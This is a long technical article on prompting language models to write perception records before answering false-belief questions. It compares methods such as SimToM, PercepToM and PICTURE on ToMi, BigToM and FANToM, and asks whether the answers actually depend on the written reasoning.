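# Do answers depend on the perception steps a language model writes? Testing the faithfulness of prompts that name what an agent perceives

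## False-belief questions, perception records and the meaning of faithfulness

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know, including when they are mistaken. Researchers test language models for it with short stories and questions, many of them adapted from tests for children. Since 2023, several groups have tried to raise models' scores by having them write down which events a character perceived before answering. Scores often rise, but that doesn't show whether the answers depend on what the model wrote, which is harder to determine.

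*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) includes a typical story. Liam, Jackson and Owen come into a front yard, one after another. A radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and then Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The question is whether Liam will look for the radish in the crate or the bottle.

He will look in the crate. The reasoning is obvious to most readers, but testing it requires writing it out. A model's *perception record* is the part of its text that states which events a character did or did not perceive. No sentence in this story mentions anyone seeing anything, so to write the record, a model needs a rule about who perceives what. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) supply such a rule in their prompts. Characters perceive whatever happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere, but they always perceive their own actions, so a person who walks out still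 perceives walking out. This rule gives the following record.

| Event | Who perceives it |
|---|---|
| 1. Liam enters the front yard | Liam |
| 2. Jackson enters the front yard | Liam, Jackson |
| 3. Owen enters the front yard | Liam, Jackson, Owen |
| 4. The radish is in the crate | Liam, Jackson, Owen |
| 5. Liam leaves the front yard | Liam, Jackson, Owen |
| 6. Owen moves the radish to the bottle | Jackson, Owen |

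Liam's name is missing only from the last row. Event 4 is the last thing he perceived about the radish, and nothing he perceived afterwards gives him a reason to think it has moved, so he believes it is in the crate. If he wants the radish and acts on that belief, he goes to the crate. A *gold record* is a record that annotators or a fixed rule have established as correct, and the table is a gold record for this story.

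### True belief, false belief and beliefs about beliefs

The radish question is a *false-belief question* because the right answer is what the target character, Liam, wrongly believes. If Owen had moved the radish before Liam left, the same question would be a *true-belief question*, and the answer would be "bottle", because Liam's belief would match the facts.

Test designers need both true-belief and false-belief questions, because a model that always gives the radish's actual location will get the first kind right and the second kind wrong. Some older models came close to doing that. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo what characters would do next, without instructing it to reason first. It answered 96% of the true-belief questions correctly and 12.5% of the false-belief ones.

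These stories derive from the Sally-Anne task, which the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. This is a first-order question, which is about one person's belief about the world. A second-order question is about one person's belief about another's belief, for instance "Where does Jackson think Liam will look?" The answer is still the crate, but reaching it requires more of the record. Jackson saw Liam leave (row 5) before he saw the radish being moved (row 6), so he can work out that Liam missed the move.

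Psychologists call the step from the table to Liam's belief the understanding that "seeing leads to knowing". Jung and colleagues take the idea from developmental psychology, which treats it as a step towards theory of mind. They cite, among other work, a 1990 paper by Chris Pratt and Peter Bryant, which reported that young children grasp this connection when there is only one barrel to look into. A child or a model could be good at telling who saw what and still not grasp that a person who missed an event does not know it happened.

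### Three benchmarks

The radish story comes from ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published in 2019. A script fills templates with names, rooms, objects and containers, and adds distractors such as a character liking a sweatshirt. Some questions are about first- and second-order beliefs, both true and false, and others are about where the object is or was.

BigToM has more natural stories. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a causal template with slots for a desire, a percept, a belief and an action (*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, 2023). In their example, Noor wants to make a latte, fills a pitcher with oat milk and so believes the pitcher holds oat milk. An event then changes the situation, and Noor either notices the event or does not.

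FANToM, from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues in 2023, consists of conversations among several people, some of whom leave and rejoin. In one, Gianna leaves to change her clothes while Sara and Javier talk about training their pets, and the questions are about what Gianna knows when she comes back. Perception in these conversations is mostly hearing.

### From story to record to belief to answer

A model can go wrong at three places between the radish story and the word "crate".

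The *story-to-record* link is the step of filling in the table. It requires tracking who is where and applying the rule about presence and perception. Jung and colleagues call this perception inference.

In the *record-to-belief* link, the model infers what Liam believes from the rows that name Liam. This takes more than copying the rows. The model has to maintain Liam's belief about the radish from event 4 through Liam's departure, without changing it in response to event 6, which the model has just read.

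The *belief-to-answer* link is sometimes not trivial. Where Liam searches depends on what he wants as well as what he believes, and the model has to give its answer in a form the scorer accepts. Wilf and colleagues found that a model answered one ToMi question by saying Charlotte would look for the melon in the front yard, when the two acceptable answers were containers that were both in the front yard, so they added the two options to the questions.

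Experiments do not always separate the last two links. To test what they call perception-to-belief inference, Jung and colleagues give the model a gold record and then ask the benchmark's usual question, such as where Lucas will look for the boots. A wrong reply could mean that the model inferred the wrong belief, or that it inferred the right belief but gave an answer that did not follow from it.

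BigToM's template allows a more exact statement of the links. *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models* (2024) puts them into a prompt as rules: what an agent perceives determines what the agent believes, and belief and desire together determine action. In probabilities,

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept),

where the sum runs over the beliefs the agent might have. For Liam there are two candidates, crate and bottle. Given that he did not see the move, the probability that he believes "crate" is close to 1, and given that belief and a wish for the radish, so is the probability that he looks there. The percept enters the formula only by way of the belief. Anyone who already knows what Liam believes and wants learns nothing further about his search from the record.

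The formula describes Liam, whose search depends on his belief and whose belief depends on what he saw. Reading it as a description of the model too would be a mistake, because a model can write "Liam did not see the move" and then "crate" without the sentence having influenced the answer.

### What it would mean for the answer to depend on the record

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. The simplest way to get one is to add a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This method spread in 2022 and doesn't specify what the reasoning should cover, so the model may not mention where Liam is. Perception prompts are more specific. SimToM, from Wilf and colleagues, and PercepToM, from Jung and colleagues, use the record to remove the events the target character missed before the model answers (*event hiding*). Jeon and Lee's prompt,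 PICTURE, keeps the whole story and has the model state what the character does not know.

Four different properties of the resulting text are easy to run together.

A written step is *correct* if it is true of the story, and a gold record is enough to check this.

The steps are *plausible* if they look to a reader like a sensible reason for the answer. A reader can judge this without knowing anything about how the model works, so the judgement is weak evidence about the model.

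*Faithfulness* is a relation between the text and whatever produced the answer. The steps are faithful if they reflect that process.

*Causal dependence* is narrower and easier to test. The answer depends on a written step if changing that step, with everything else kept the same, would change the answer. Let f(s, r) be the answer a model gives when shown story s and record r, and let r′ be the same record except that Liam now appears in row 6. The answer depends on that row if f(s, r) is "crate" and f(s, r′) is "bottle", but not, at least for this change, if both are "crate". The choice of change matters. Deleting Jackson from row 2 should make no difference to where Liam looks, so we would learn nothing from testing that edit. For a model that samples its answers at random, we compare the probability of "crate" under the two records.

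Faithfulness and causal dependence can each occur without the other. Suppose a model infers while reading the story that Liam missed the move, favours "crate" for that reason, and then also writes down that he missed it. The record accurately reports what drove the answer, yet altering its words might not change the answer. A record might also sway the answer merely because "crate" is the last container it mentions. The answer would then depend on the record, but not on anything the record conveys about Liam.

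### How the properties come apart on the radish story

A model can write a correct perception record and still give a wrong answer. For example, it might write that Liam does not know about the move, then answer "bottle". The model derived the record correctly from the story, so the error came later. It may not have used the record, or it may have tried to use it and inferred the wrong belief from it. We can't tell which from the text alone.

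A model can also write a wrong record and still answer correctly. For example, it might write that Liam stayed and watched Owen move the radish, then answer "crate". That record implies "bottle", so either something else produced the answer or the model made a second mistake that cancelled the first. But if the model's only error is to leave Jackson's arrival off the list of things Liam saw, the record still implies "crate", and the model may have relied on it completely. A wrong record with a right answer is therefore informative only if the error involves the radish.

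The hardest case is a correct record that has no effect on the answer. The model writes out the whole table correctly and answers "crate", but it would have answered "crate" whatever the table contained, perhaps because it tends to pick the container that the story mentions first. This response looks the same as one whose answer depended on the record. Jeon and Lee print a response by GPT-3.5-Turbo to the radish story with PICTURE. It has six numbered lines, the last of which correctly says that Liam does not know about the move, followed by the answer "crate". The response is correct and plausible, but only an intervention such as swapping r for r′ could show whether it is faithful, meaning that the answer depended on the record.

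Jeon and Lee also print two responses by the same model with SimToM, both with a wrong record and a wrong answer. In one, a baker called Amaury has a jar of raisins, which his assistant swaps for sultanas. The filtered story keeps the swap but drops the one sentence that mentions Amaury not noticing it, and the model answers "sultanas", as the filtered story implies. In the other, the filtered version of the radish story keeps only Liam entering and leaving, and omits both sentences about the radish. The model answers "bottle", a word that could have reached the answering step only through the list of options. A tally would count the two responses the same way, although only the sultanas answer is what one would expect from a model that used its record.

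### Why higher accuracy is not enough

If a perception prompt raises a model's score on false-belief questions by twenty points, the gain could have several explanations. The natural one is that the model now writes down who saw what and reasons from it, but several more mundane ones predict the same result.

One possible explanation for a gain from a perception prompt is that any additional text changes the answers. Wilf and colleagues gave models a general instruction to reason step by step, with no mention of perception. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 74.25%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 67.25% to 34%. These models date from 2023, and the direction of the effect is evidently not stable. But if a generic instruction can add almost fifty points, a gain of twenty from a perception prompt is not by itself evidence about perception.

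SimToM's gain might also come from using two separate requests, one to filter the story and one to answer the question. Wilf and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo by keeping the two requests but replacing the perception step with general reasoning. Accuracy on the same ToMi questions was 31.75%, compared with 81% for SimToM, so the two-request format did not produce the gain.

Smaller differences in wording can also matter. The Llama 2 models in the study often declined to answer, which counted as an error and could push scores below the 50% expected from guessing. For those models on ToMi, SimToM's answering prompt included an instruction not to reply that there was too little information, which the baseline prompt lacked. Some of the improvement over the baseline may just be due to fewer refusals.

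Deleting event 6 also shortens the radish story, leaving one radish and one container. A model can then answer "crate" by looking up where the radish is, without considering Liam. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that removing the unseen events turns the case into a simple true-belief scenario. The answer does depend on the record, because the record determines which sentences remain. But the gain does not show that the model connected not seeing with not knowing, because the deletion had already removed the event Liam did not see.

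Training experiments give a more direct reason for caution. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on stories of this type. They rewarded the models for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format and for answering correctly, but not for the content of the reasoning. They then tested the models on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with beliefs nested up to four deep. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 40.67% to 79.17% while its responses became 88.4% shorter, and often it did little more than repeat its answer. Models they trained on the correct answers alone, with no reasoning text, did about as well or better. The experiments did not involve perception prompts, and training on 3,200 questions about some 900 similar stories may teach shortcuts that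 a prompt would not. Still, the results show that a model can reach high scores on these benchmarks without writing out who believes what.

The larger models in the same study continued to write long, good reasoning. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.83%. It still reached 77.33% when they removed the concluding sentence from each text, so the rest of the reasoning contained information that GPT-4o-mini could use to reach the answer. These results do not show whether the 7-billion-parameter model used its reasoning in the same way.

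More recent models trained to write long reasoning before they answer (*reasoning models*) still have this difficulty. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared such models, including DeepSeek-R1, with counterparts that lack this training, and found that the reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks. Limiting the length of their reasoning raised their accuracy. The paper attributes this to their tendency to match the most likely option on the list instead of deducing the answer step by step. A model that treated "crate" and "bottle" this way could write several paragraphs about what Liam saw and still choose between the two words for other reasons.

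## How the prompts work and what the answering step can see

Swapping one perception record for another is informative only if we know what else was in the model's input when it answered. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so a program has to include in each new request whatever the model should use. In a *one-call prompt*, the model writes the record and the answer in a single response, with the whole story still in its input. In a *two-call prompt*, the model answers in a separate request, and the designer chooses what text that request contains.

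### Filtering the story before the question

SimToM uses two model calls. For the radish story, the first call contains the story's six sentences, Liam's name, three rules about who knows what, and an instruction to output only the events Liam knows about. A script takes the name from the question (in ToMi it is always the third word), but the first call does not include the rest of the question or the options. A model that follows the rules returns sentences 1 to 5. The second call contains those five sentences, the line "You are Liam", the question, and the options "crate" and "bottle".

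For BigToM, Wilf and colleagues wrote a different first prompt, which relies on the last sentence of each story stating whether the character noticed the change. The model copies out the whole story if the character noticed, and stops just before the change if not. It can therefore infer perception by reading one sentence, so a good BigToM score is weak evidence that a model can work out who saw what.

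Using only one name works poorly for second-order questions. In "Where does Jackson think that Liam searches for the radish?", the third word is Jackson. He perceived everything except Liam's arrival, so the filter removes only sentence 1 and leaves the move to the bottle in the text. The answering call then has to do the false-belief reasoning without help. GPT-4's scores on ToMi fit this. SimToM raised its accuracy from 2% to 95% on first-order false-belief questions, but only from 49% to 80.5% on second-order ones. An ordinary step-by-step instruction reached 85.5% on the second-order questions.

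PercepToM separates the work further. Its first call contains the story and asks the model to list who perceives each sentence, in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. This call does not include the question or identify the target character. In a correct list for the radish story, the sentence about the bottle is paired with Jackson and Owen. Ordinary code then uses string matching to select the sentences paired with Liam, and the final call presents them as the scenes Liam knows about, followed by the question.

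Because of the string matching, PercepToM's final call contains only sentences from the original story, and the model's record affects the answer only through a yes-or-no decision on each sentence. A six-sentence story has 2⁶ = 64 possible filtered versions, few enough for an experimenter to run the answering call on all of them. SimToM's first call returns free text, to which a model can add things. When Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a dataset of more realistic situations, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes invented material, and in one case it built a detailed perspective on a premise that appeared nowhere in the question.

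### Graphs and states in place of a filter

The idea of answering from only the part of the story that one character knows about predates both prompts. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar et al., 2023) introduced SymbolicToM, which keeps a graph of each character's beliefs. The nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and the edges are relations such as "is in".

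The program reads one sentence at a time. At sentence 6, a language model restates the move as its result, "The radish is in the bottle". A model trained to detect contradictions finds that this contradicts the edge between radish and crate. The program adds the new edge, counts every character connected to it through the graph as a witness, and then deletes the old edge. Jackson's and Owen's graphs change, but Liam's still has the radish in the crate.

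Other graphs represent beliefs about beliefs. The graph for what Jackson thinks Liam believes changes only when both witness an event, so it too still has the crate. Nesting to depth *m* with *n* characters requires *n^m* graphs. Three characters require 9 graphs at depth two, which is as far as Sclar and colleagues went, and would require 81 at depth four.

Finally, the program rewrites the question as "Where is the radish?" and gives a language model only the sentences behind Liam's graph, so the model no longer has to take anyone's perspective. With this method, GPT-3-Davinci's average score across ToMi question types rose 38 points to 92%. Jung and colleagues later ran SymbolicToM with five models from 2023 and 2024, and all five scored 97.7% on false-belief questions. These identical scores suggest that the remaining errors came from the sentences the program retrieved, and that the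 choice of answering model hardly mattered.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, developed a recursive method, RecToM, which they published in June 2026. A language model first translates each event *e_t* into facts to add or remove, and a fixed rule accumulates these into a state *s_t* of the world after that event. The model then judges which states and events a character could observe. The character's believed state *ŝ_t* is

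ŝ_t = s_t if the character can observe s_t, and otherwise ŝ_t = f(ŝ_{t−1}, e_t),

where *f* carries the previous belief forward and revises it only if the character observed *e_t*. Liam could observe neither the state after event 6 nor the event itself, so his belief about the radish carries over from event 5. With SimToM, the answering model has to assume for itself that Liam's belief persists. In RecToM a rule writes that belief down.

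For the question about what Jackson thinks, RecToM builds Jackson's perspective from the full story, then builds Liam's perspective from Jackson's. "Liam believes φ" holds in a perspective exactly when φ holds in the perspective built for Liam from it. Lei and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way satisfy KD45, a standard set of axioms for belief that requires, among other things, a character's beliefs to be consistent. The proof covers only this construction, so the model can still be wrong about who observed what.

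The answering call receives only the last state of the innermost perspective and a plain question about where things are. Lei and colleagues report 100% accuracy with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 on Hi-ToM, where questions are nested up to four deep. But the model does only part of the work, because the rules for what counts as observable come with the task (in Hi-ToM everyone observes every entrance and exit), and fixed rules handle the routine updates and the nesting.

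### Prompts that keep the story in view

*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) changes only the opening words of the response. Its method, Shoes-of-Others prefixing, would make the model's output begin "Let's put ourselves in Liam's shoes", and the model would continue from there. The story, question and options all stay in the model's input. The model doesn't have to list who perceived what, so it may write no perception record.

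They tested it not on ToMi but on two benchmarks in which the situation stays the same throughout, ToMATO (conversations) and ToMBench (short narratives). Both ask about intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge as well as beliefs. On ToMATO's first-order questions, Llama-3-8B scored 54.9% with no reasoning instruction, 64.0% when its output had to open with "Let's think step-by-step", and 67.5% when it had to open with the sentence about shoes. It scored 51.6% when the sentence about shoes was in the prompt instead. OpenAI's models did not let users fix the opening words of the output, so the paper reports results for those models only with the weaker version, which puts the sentence in the prompt.

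The method does not always help. On ToMBench's questions about desires, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 47.3%, and on second-order false beliefs, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with the step-by-step opening. Including the character's name seems to matter a great deal. Replacing it with "others" cut Llama-3-8B's ToMATO score from 62.8% to 29.4%, and another wording without a name gave 16.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer, which has little to do with perspective. Shinoda and colleagues also argue, based on another model's judgement, that their opening makes the reasoning more faithful.

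PICTURE, which Jeon and Lee published in August 2026, is harder to classify. Its first call contains the rules, the whole story and the question, followed by "What events does and does not Liam know about?" and an instruction to answer by thinking step by step. The second call is meant to extract a clean answer and contains only the first call's response and the question.

PICTURE uses two calls, and the second does not contain the original story. But the first response usually restates the events, including the ones Liam missed, and ends with a conclusion that the second call can copy. The model therefore settles the answer in the first call, with the full story in its input. The BigToM version also tells the model to use the original story as well as the events the character knows about. When asking whether answers depend on the written perception steps, it makes more sense to treat PICTURE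 as a one-call prompt with a clean-up step.

### Routes from the story to the answer

| Method | Is the question in the input when the model works out who perceived what? | What the final call contains |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | No, only the character's name | Filtered story, question, options |
| PercepToM | No | Selected original sentences, question, sometimes options |
| SymbolicToM | No | Sentences from one belief graph, question about reality |
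| RecToM | No, only the characters' names | Last state of one perspective, question about reality |
| Shoes-of-Others | Yes | Story, question, options, reasoning so far |
| PICTURE | Yes | First response, question, options |

Let *s* be the story, *r* the record, and *q* the question with any options. When the final call includes the story, the answer is a function f(s, r, q). In the first four rows of the table, the answer is g(r, q), and the story affects it only through the record, which an earlier step produced from the story. Changing the story while keeping the record fixed would not change the input to the final call. This needs no experiment to establish, because the program does not paste the story into that call.

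The answer need not depend on the record, since *g* could ignore *r* and respond only to *q*. One way *q* can supply information missing from the record is through its answer options. They were the only possible source of "bottle" in the SimToM response whose filtered story had no radish in it. FANToM's options reveal more. After PercepToM has removed the conversation Gianna missed, one option in the final call still reveals part of it by stating that Sara and Javier discussed training their pets, Bruno and Snowflake.

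Prior expectations can also influence answers. In a small study with human readers, Sclar and colleagues used a story in which Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen. Someone then moves the object. When the object was a hat and the new container was a box, 80% of answers matched the official label, "basket", compared with 20% when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry. Pantries are usually in kitchens, where Ethan now was. A language model may have picked up similar expectations from human writing, and deleting the sentence about the move does not remove them if "pantry" is still an option.

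Keeping the question out of the first call guards against a different problem, which is that a model may choose an answer first and then write the perception record to fit it. For example, a model given the question could settle on "bottle" and then write that Liam watched the move. SimToM's first call leaves the question out, but a story with one radish, two containers and a departure makes it easy to guess, especially for a model that was trained on ToMi. PercepToM's first call is somewhat safer because it does not single out Liam.

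When the answering step can see the story, the model can answer without using the record, which makes edits to the record harder to interpret. Suppose an experimenter changes the record so that Liam is present for the move, and the model still answers "crate". The model may have ignored the record, or it may have used the record, detected a conflict with the story, and followed the story. SimToM rules out the second explanation because its answering step does not see the story.

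### Does the separate call matter?

Wilf and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In their one-call version, they tell the model to list the events the character knows about, then ignore the original story and answer from that list.

| GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToMi, false belief | BigToM, false belief | ToMi, all | BigToM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 67.25% | 41.0% | 68.6% | 66.38% |
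| SimToM, two calls | 81.0% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 81.62% |
| SimToM, one call | 58.75% | 50.75% | 67.5% | 54.75% |

The one-call version lost about 20 points on false-belief questions in both benchmarks, and on ToMi it did worse than asking the question alone. Wilf and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking works best as a separate prompt. They add that models working in a single call often answer according to where things really are, as one would expect if the model had access to the story and answered from it instead of from its own record.

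That may be what happened, but the ablation changes two things at once. The model now has the story when it answers and the question when it writes the record. The lower score could come from worse records or from the model not using them. The BigToM results also don't fit a model that reports reality, because such a model would do well on true-belief questions. Accuracy on those was only 58.75%, compared with 91.75% for the question alone. Accuracy on both types of question was not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The one-call prompt for BigToM is long and contains the story twice, so the model may have failed to follow the task.

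A comparison in an appendix to the same paper casts more doubt on the need for a second call. Wilf and colleagues added SimToM's three rules about who knows what to an ordinary step-by-step prompt, which still used a single response and showed the model the whole story. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 34% to 78.75%, almost as high as SimToM's 81%. Jeon and Lee reported similar accuracies of 78.8% for the step-by-step prompt with rules and 81.0% for SimToM. Wilf and colleagues comment that the rules make no difference, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of over 44 points.

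However, the rules lowered the step-by-step prompt's accuracy on true-belief questions from 77.5% to 48%, close to SimToM's 51%. They may have made the model more likely to conclude that a character had missed something, whether or not the character had. Accuracy on questions about where the object was or had been also fell, from 97.5% to 79.5%, while SimToM scored 100% on those. So the separate call helped somewhat on ToMi, but little on the false-belief questions it was meant for.

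### Accuracy, and where the methods lose

In Jung and colleagues' original experiments, the clearest gains came from models that did badly without help. PercepToM raised Claude 3 Sonnet from 27.7% to 93.7% on ToMi's false-belief questions, and GPT-4 Turbo from 78.0% to 100%. But it lowered Llama-3-70B from 80.3% to 74.4%, while a step-by-step prompt raised that model to 90.0%.

GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, and two groups tested it on ToMi with these prompts.

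| GPT-4o on ToMi | False belief, Jung and colleagues | False belief, Jeon and Lee | True belief, Jung and colleagues | True belief, Jeon and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 90.4% | 80.2% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Step by step | 98.7% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 70.5% |
| Plan, then solve | – | 89.1% | – | 67.8% |
| SimToM | 45.0% | 88.1% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| PercepToM | 91.5% | 88.1% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
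| PICTURE | – | 90.5% | – | 91.1% |

In Jung and colleagues' own results, plain step-by-step reasoning beats PercepToM by 7 points on false beliefs. System 2 Attention (93.3%) also beats it, by a smaller margin. That prompt has the model extract the relevant parts of the text without regard to who perceived them. In Jeon and Lee's results, a generic instruction to make a plan and carry it out scores slightly higher than both event-hiding methods and only 1.4 points lower than PICTURE. For this model and these questions, there is little evidence that writing about perception helps more than other kinds of reasoning.

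SimToM's two false-belief scores differ by 43 points. The research groups used different samples of questions, and PercepToM's original prompt requires an open answer, while Jeon and Lee offer two options. Nothing in SimToM's design would lead us to expect such a large gap, so comparisons within a column are much safer than comparisons between columns.

PICTURE's main advantage in the table is on true-belief questions, where it leads SimToM by 19 points. On FANToM, PICTURE instead has the best GPT-4o score on false beliefs (91.5%, against 79.6% for SimToM) but the worst of all six prompts on true beliefs (79.6%, against 92.7% for PercepToM). Asking what a character does not know may make the model more likely to answer that the character doesn't know, which would help on FANToM's false-belief questions and hurt on its true-belief ones. The ToMi scores show no such bias, so this is at most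 part of the explanation.

Event hiding helps more with long conversations. Jung and colleagues give credit on FANToM only when a model correctly answers five types of question about the same piece of information. On false-belief conversations, GPT-4o scored 1.7% with the question alone, 24.1% with step-by-step reasoning and 56.6% with PercepToM.

Jeon and Lee also tested three newer models. On ToMi's false-belief questions, PICTURE scored 82.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, 85.3% with Qwen3 8B and 86.3% with Gemma 3 12B, between 7 and 10 points ahead of the better event-hiding method. On FANToM, its lead over the next-best prompt was only about two points. On BigToM's false-belief questions, SimToM scored 67.8% with Gemma 3, compared with 75.8% for the question alone and 91.0% for the generic planning prompt. The largest of these models has 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about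 the leading models of 2026.

PICTURE also scores lower than some more elaborate systems. One of these, Agentic-ToM, gives the model analysis tools it can call. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Agentic-ToM scored 64.5% on FANToM's false beliefs, compared with 58.1% for PICTURE, though PICTURE scored higher on ToMi and BigToM.

Jeon and Lee also varied the wording of PICTURE's central question, testing GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi. Six phrasings of the question about what the character knows all scored between 82.3% and 83.5% on false beliefs. Replacing it with a remark about the weather gave 57.8%. But an instruction to ignore completely what the character thinks still gave 76.7%, well above the 64.6% for the question alone. If the gain came only from asking the model to track the character's knowledge, that instruction should have eliminated the gain. Perhaps any mention of what the character thinks draws the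 model's attention to it.

### What strict formats cost

Jeon and Lee blame the weaknesses of event hiding on its rigid output format. SimToM's first call must return a subset of the story, and PercepToM's must return a valid JSON list. They cite *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found that format restrictions can make language models reason worse. In the most extreme case with PercepToM, Llama 2 7B failed to produce valid JSON for over 95% of the questions, and Jeon and Lee left out its score. Jung and colleagues chose JSON because programs can parse it and people can read it, and they cite other work that uses it to improve a model's output.

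Invalid JSON clearly hurts the performance of weak models. It is less clear that strict formats explain the rest of the gap, and one of Jeon and Lee's ablations is evidence against it. In that ablation, they kept SimToM's filtering step but let GPT-3.5-Turbo reason step by step before answering from the filtered story.

| GPT-3.5-Turbo, false belief | ToMi | BigToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, whole story | 55.3% | 56.1% | 49.1% |
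| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.4% | 27.0% |
| SimToM with step-by-step answer | 81.5% | 74.2% | 52.8% |
| PICTURE | 83.5% | 86.0% | 58.1% |

They conclude that adding chain of thought to event hiding brings limited and unstable benefits. The results on ToMi and BigToM support this. On FANToM, however, adding chain of thought almost doubled accuracy and shrank the gap to PICTURE from 31 points to 5, even though the filtering step kept the same format. Most of SimToM's deficit there came from making the model answer without reasoning first. Format could explain more of the 12-point gap on BigToM.

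In another ablation, Jeon and Lee had the model reason freely, as in PICTURE, then filter the story and answer from the filtered story alone. Accuracy fell from 58.1% to 34.6% on FANToM and by less than two points on ToMi. They attribute the drop to filtering errors. But this version also discards the free reasoning before the final answer, so it has the same problem as plain SimToM.

A strict format makes experiments on dependence easier. In PercepToM's list, an experimenter can add Liam's name beside the sentence about the bottle without changing anything else. Jeon and Lee's printed PICTURE response to the radish story is harder to edit. Line 6 states that Liam does not know about the move, and two other statements support it: line 5, that he no longer knows what happens in the front yard, and a closing sentence that names the crate as the last place he knew of. Changing only line 6 would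 make the record contradict itself, while changing all three statements would rewrite the conclusion along with the record.

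## Whether the record is right and whether the model can use it

A model can answer wrongly because its perception record is wrong or because it fails to use a correct one, and a single accuracy score does not distinguish the two. Jung and colleagues made gold records for two benchmarks to score perception inference and perception-to-belief inference separately.

### Two datasets with gold records

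Percept-ToMi has 600 questions, 150 for each combination of first- or second-order and true or false belief. Jung and colleagues took each sentence's perceivers from SymbolicToM, which uses graphs to track who witnesses what. They checked 50 outputs, found two kinds of error, and corrected both throughout the dataset. SymbolicToM had listed everyone in the room as perceiving sentences like "Olivia loves the skirt", so they kept only Olivia. It had also listed nobody for some sentences about an object's location, so they filled in the names from the next sentence.

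The correction to the skirt sentence may have made the test slightly unfair. According to the prompt, characters perceive everything that happens where they are, with no exception for private opinions. A model that follows this instruction and lists Olivia's companions loses credit. The benchmark's questions never depend on who likes the skirt, so the ToMi scores may understate how well models tracked the events the questions do depend on.

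For Percept-FANToM, one author marked by hand when each character joined and left a conversation, and a script assigned the utterances in between. The dataset covers 340 true-belief and 539 false-belief conversations of about 24 utterances each. Two authors' annotations agreed on all 20 samples they compared, which is unsurprising with such mechanical criteria. A character who returns with "you guys are having an interesting conversation" counts as present only from that remark, although she must have heard something already. The sample prompt in the paper leaves Javier out of the audience for Sara's goodbye to Gianna, though he was there and the annotation includes him. Neither affects what Gianna missed while she was away.

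The perception score is the percentage of sentences or utterances for which the model names the right perceivers, averaged over stories. One wrong row in the radish story gives a score of 83%, whether the model leaves Jackson out of row 2, which is harmless, or adds Liam to row 6, which implies the wrong answer.

Jung and colleagues report ordinary accuracy for belief questions on ToMi, but FANToM's scoring rule is much stricter. To get credit for one piece of information, a model must correctly choose what a character believes about it, list everyone who can answer a question about it, list everyone who has access to it, and answer yes-or-no versions of both list questions. A model that got each of these five question types right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get credit for 0.8⁵ = 33% of the pieces of information.

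### How well models name the perceivers

Jung and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The models' mean perception accuracy was 78.1% on ToMi and 92.6% on FANToM, which amounts to fewer than two wrong utterances per FANToM conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini lowered the ToMi average. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22.8% on true-belief stories and 58.5% on false-belief ones, and Gemini scored 42.5% and 73.3%. The other six models averaged about 88%.

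Perception errors do not seem to explain why most of these models did so poorly on false-belief questions. Claude 3 Sonnet named perceivers equally well in both kinds of ToMi story (88.6%), yet it answered 89.4% of the true-belief questions correctly and only 27.7% of the false-belief ones. Its records must usually have been right about the move, the one row where an error would matter in false-belief stories, because its false-belief accuracy was 93.7% when PercepToM used those records to remove the unseen events.

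Jung and colleagues also compared the eight models and found no strong correlation between perception accuracy and belief accuracy. The correlation was near zero for ToMi's true-belief questions, and moderate but not statistically significant elsewhere. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Sonnet result. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation calculated from the published scores for ToMi's false-belief questions is about 0.52, which is compatible with a real relationship. On FANToM's false-belief conversations, no model scored above 1.7% without help, so there was almost no variation for perception accuracy to predict.

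A newer benchmark, *CogToM*, reports much lower scores in its "Percept" category. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from late 2025, on 46 tasks adapted mostly from psychology. The median "Percept" score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

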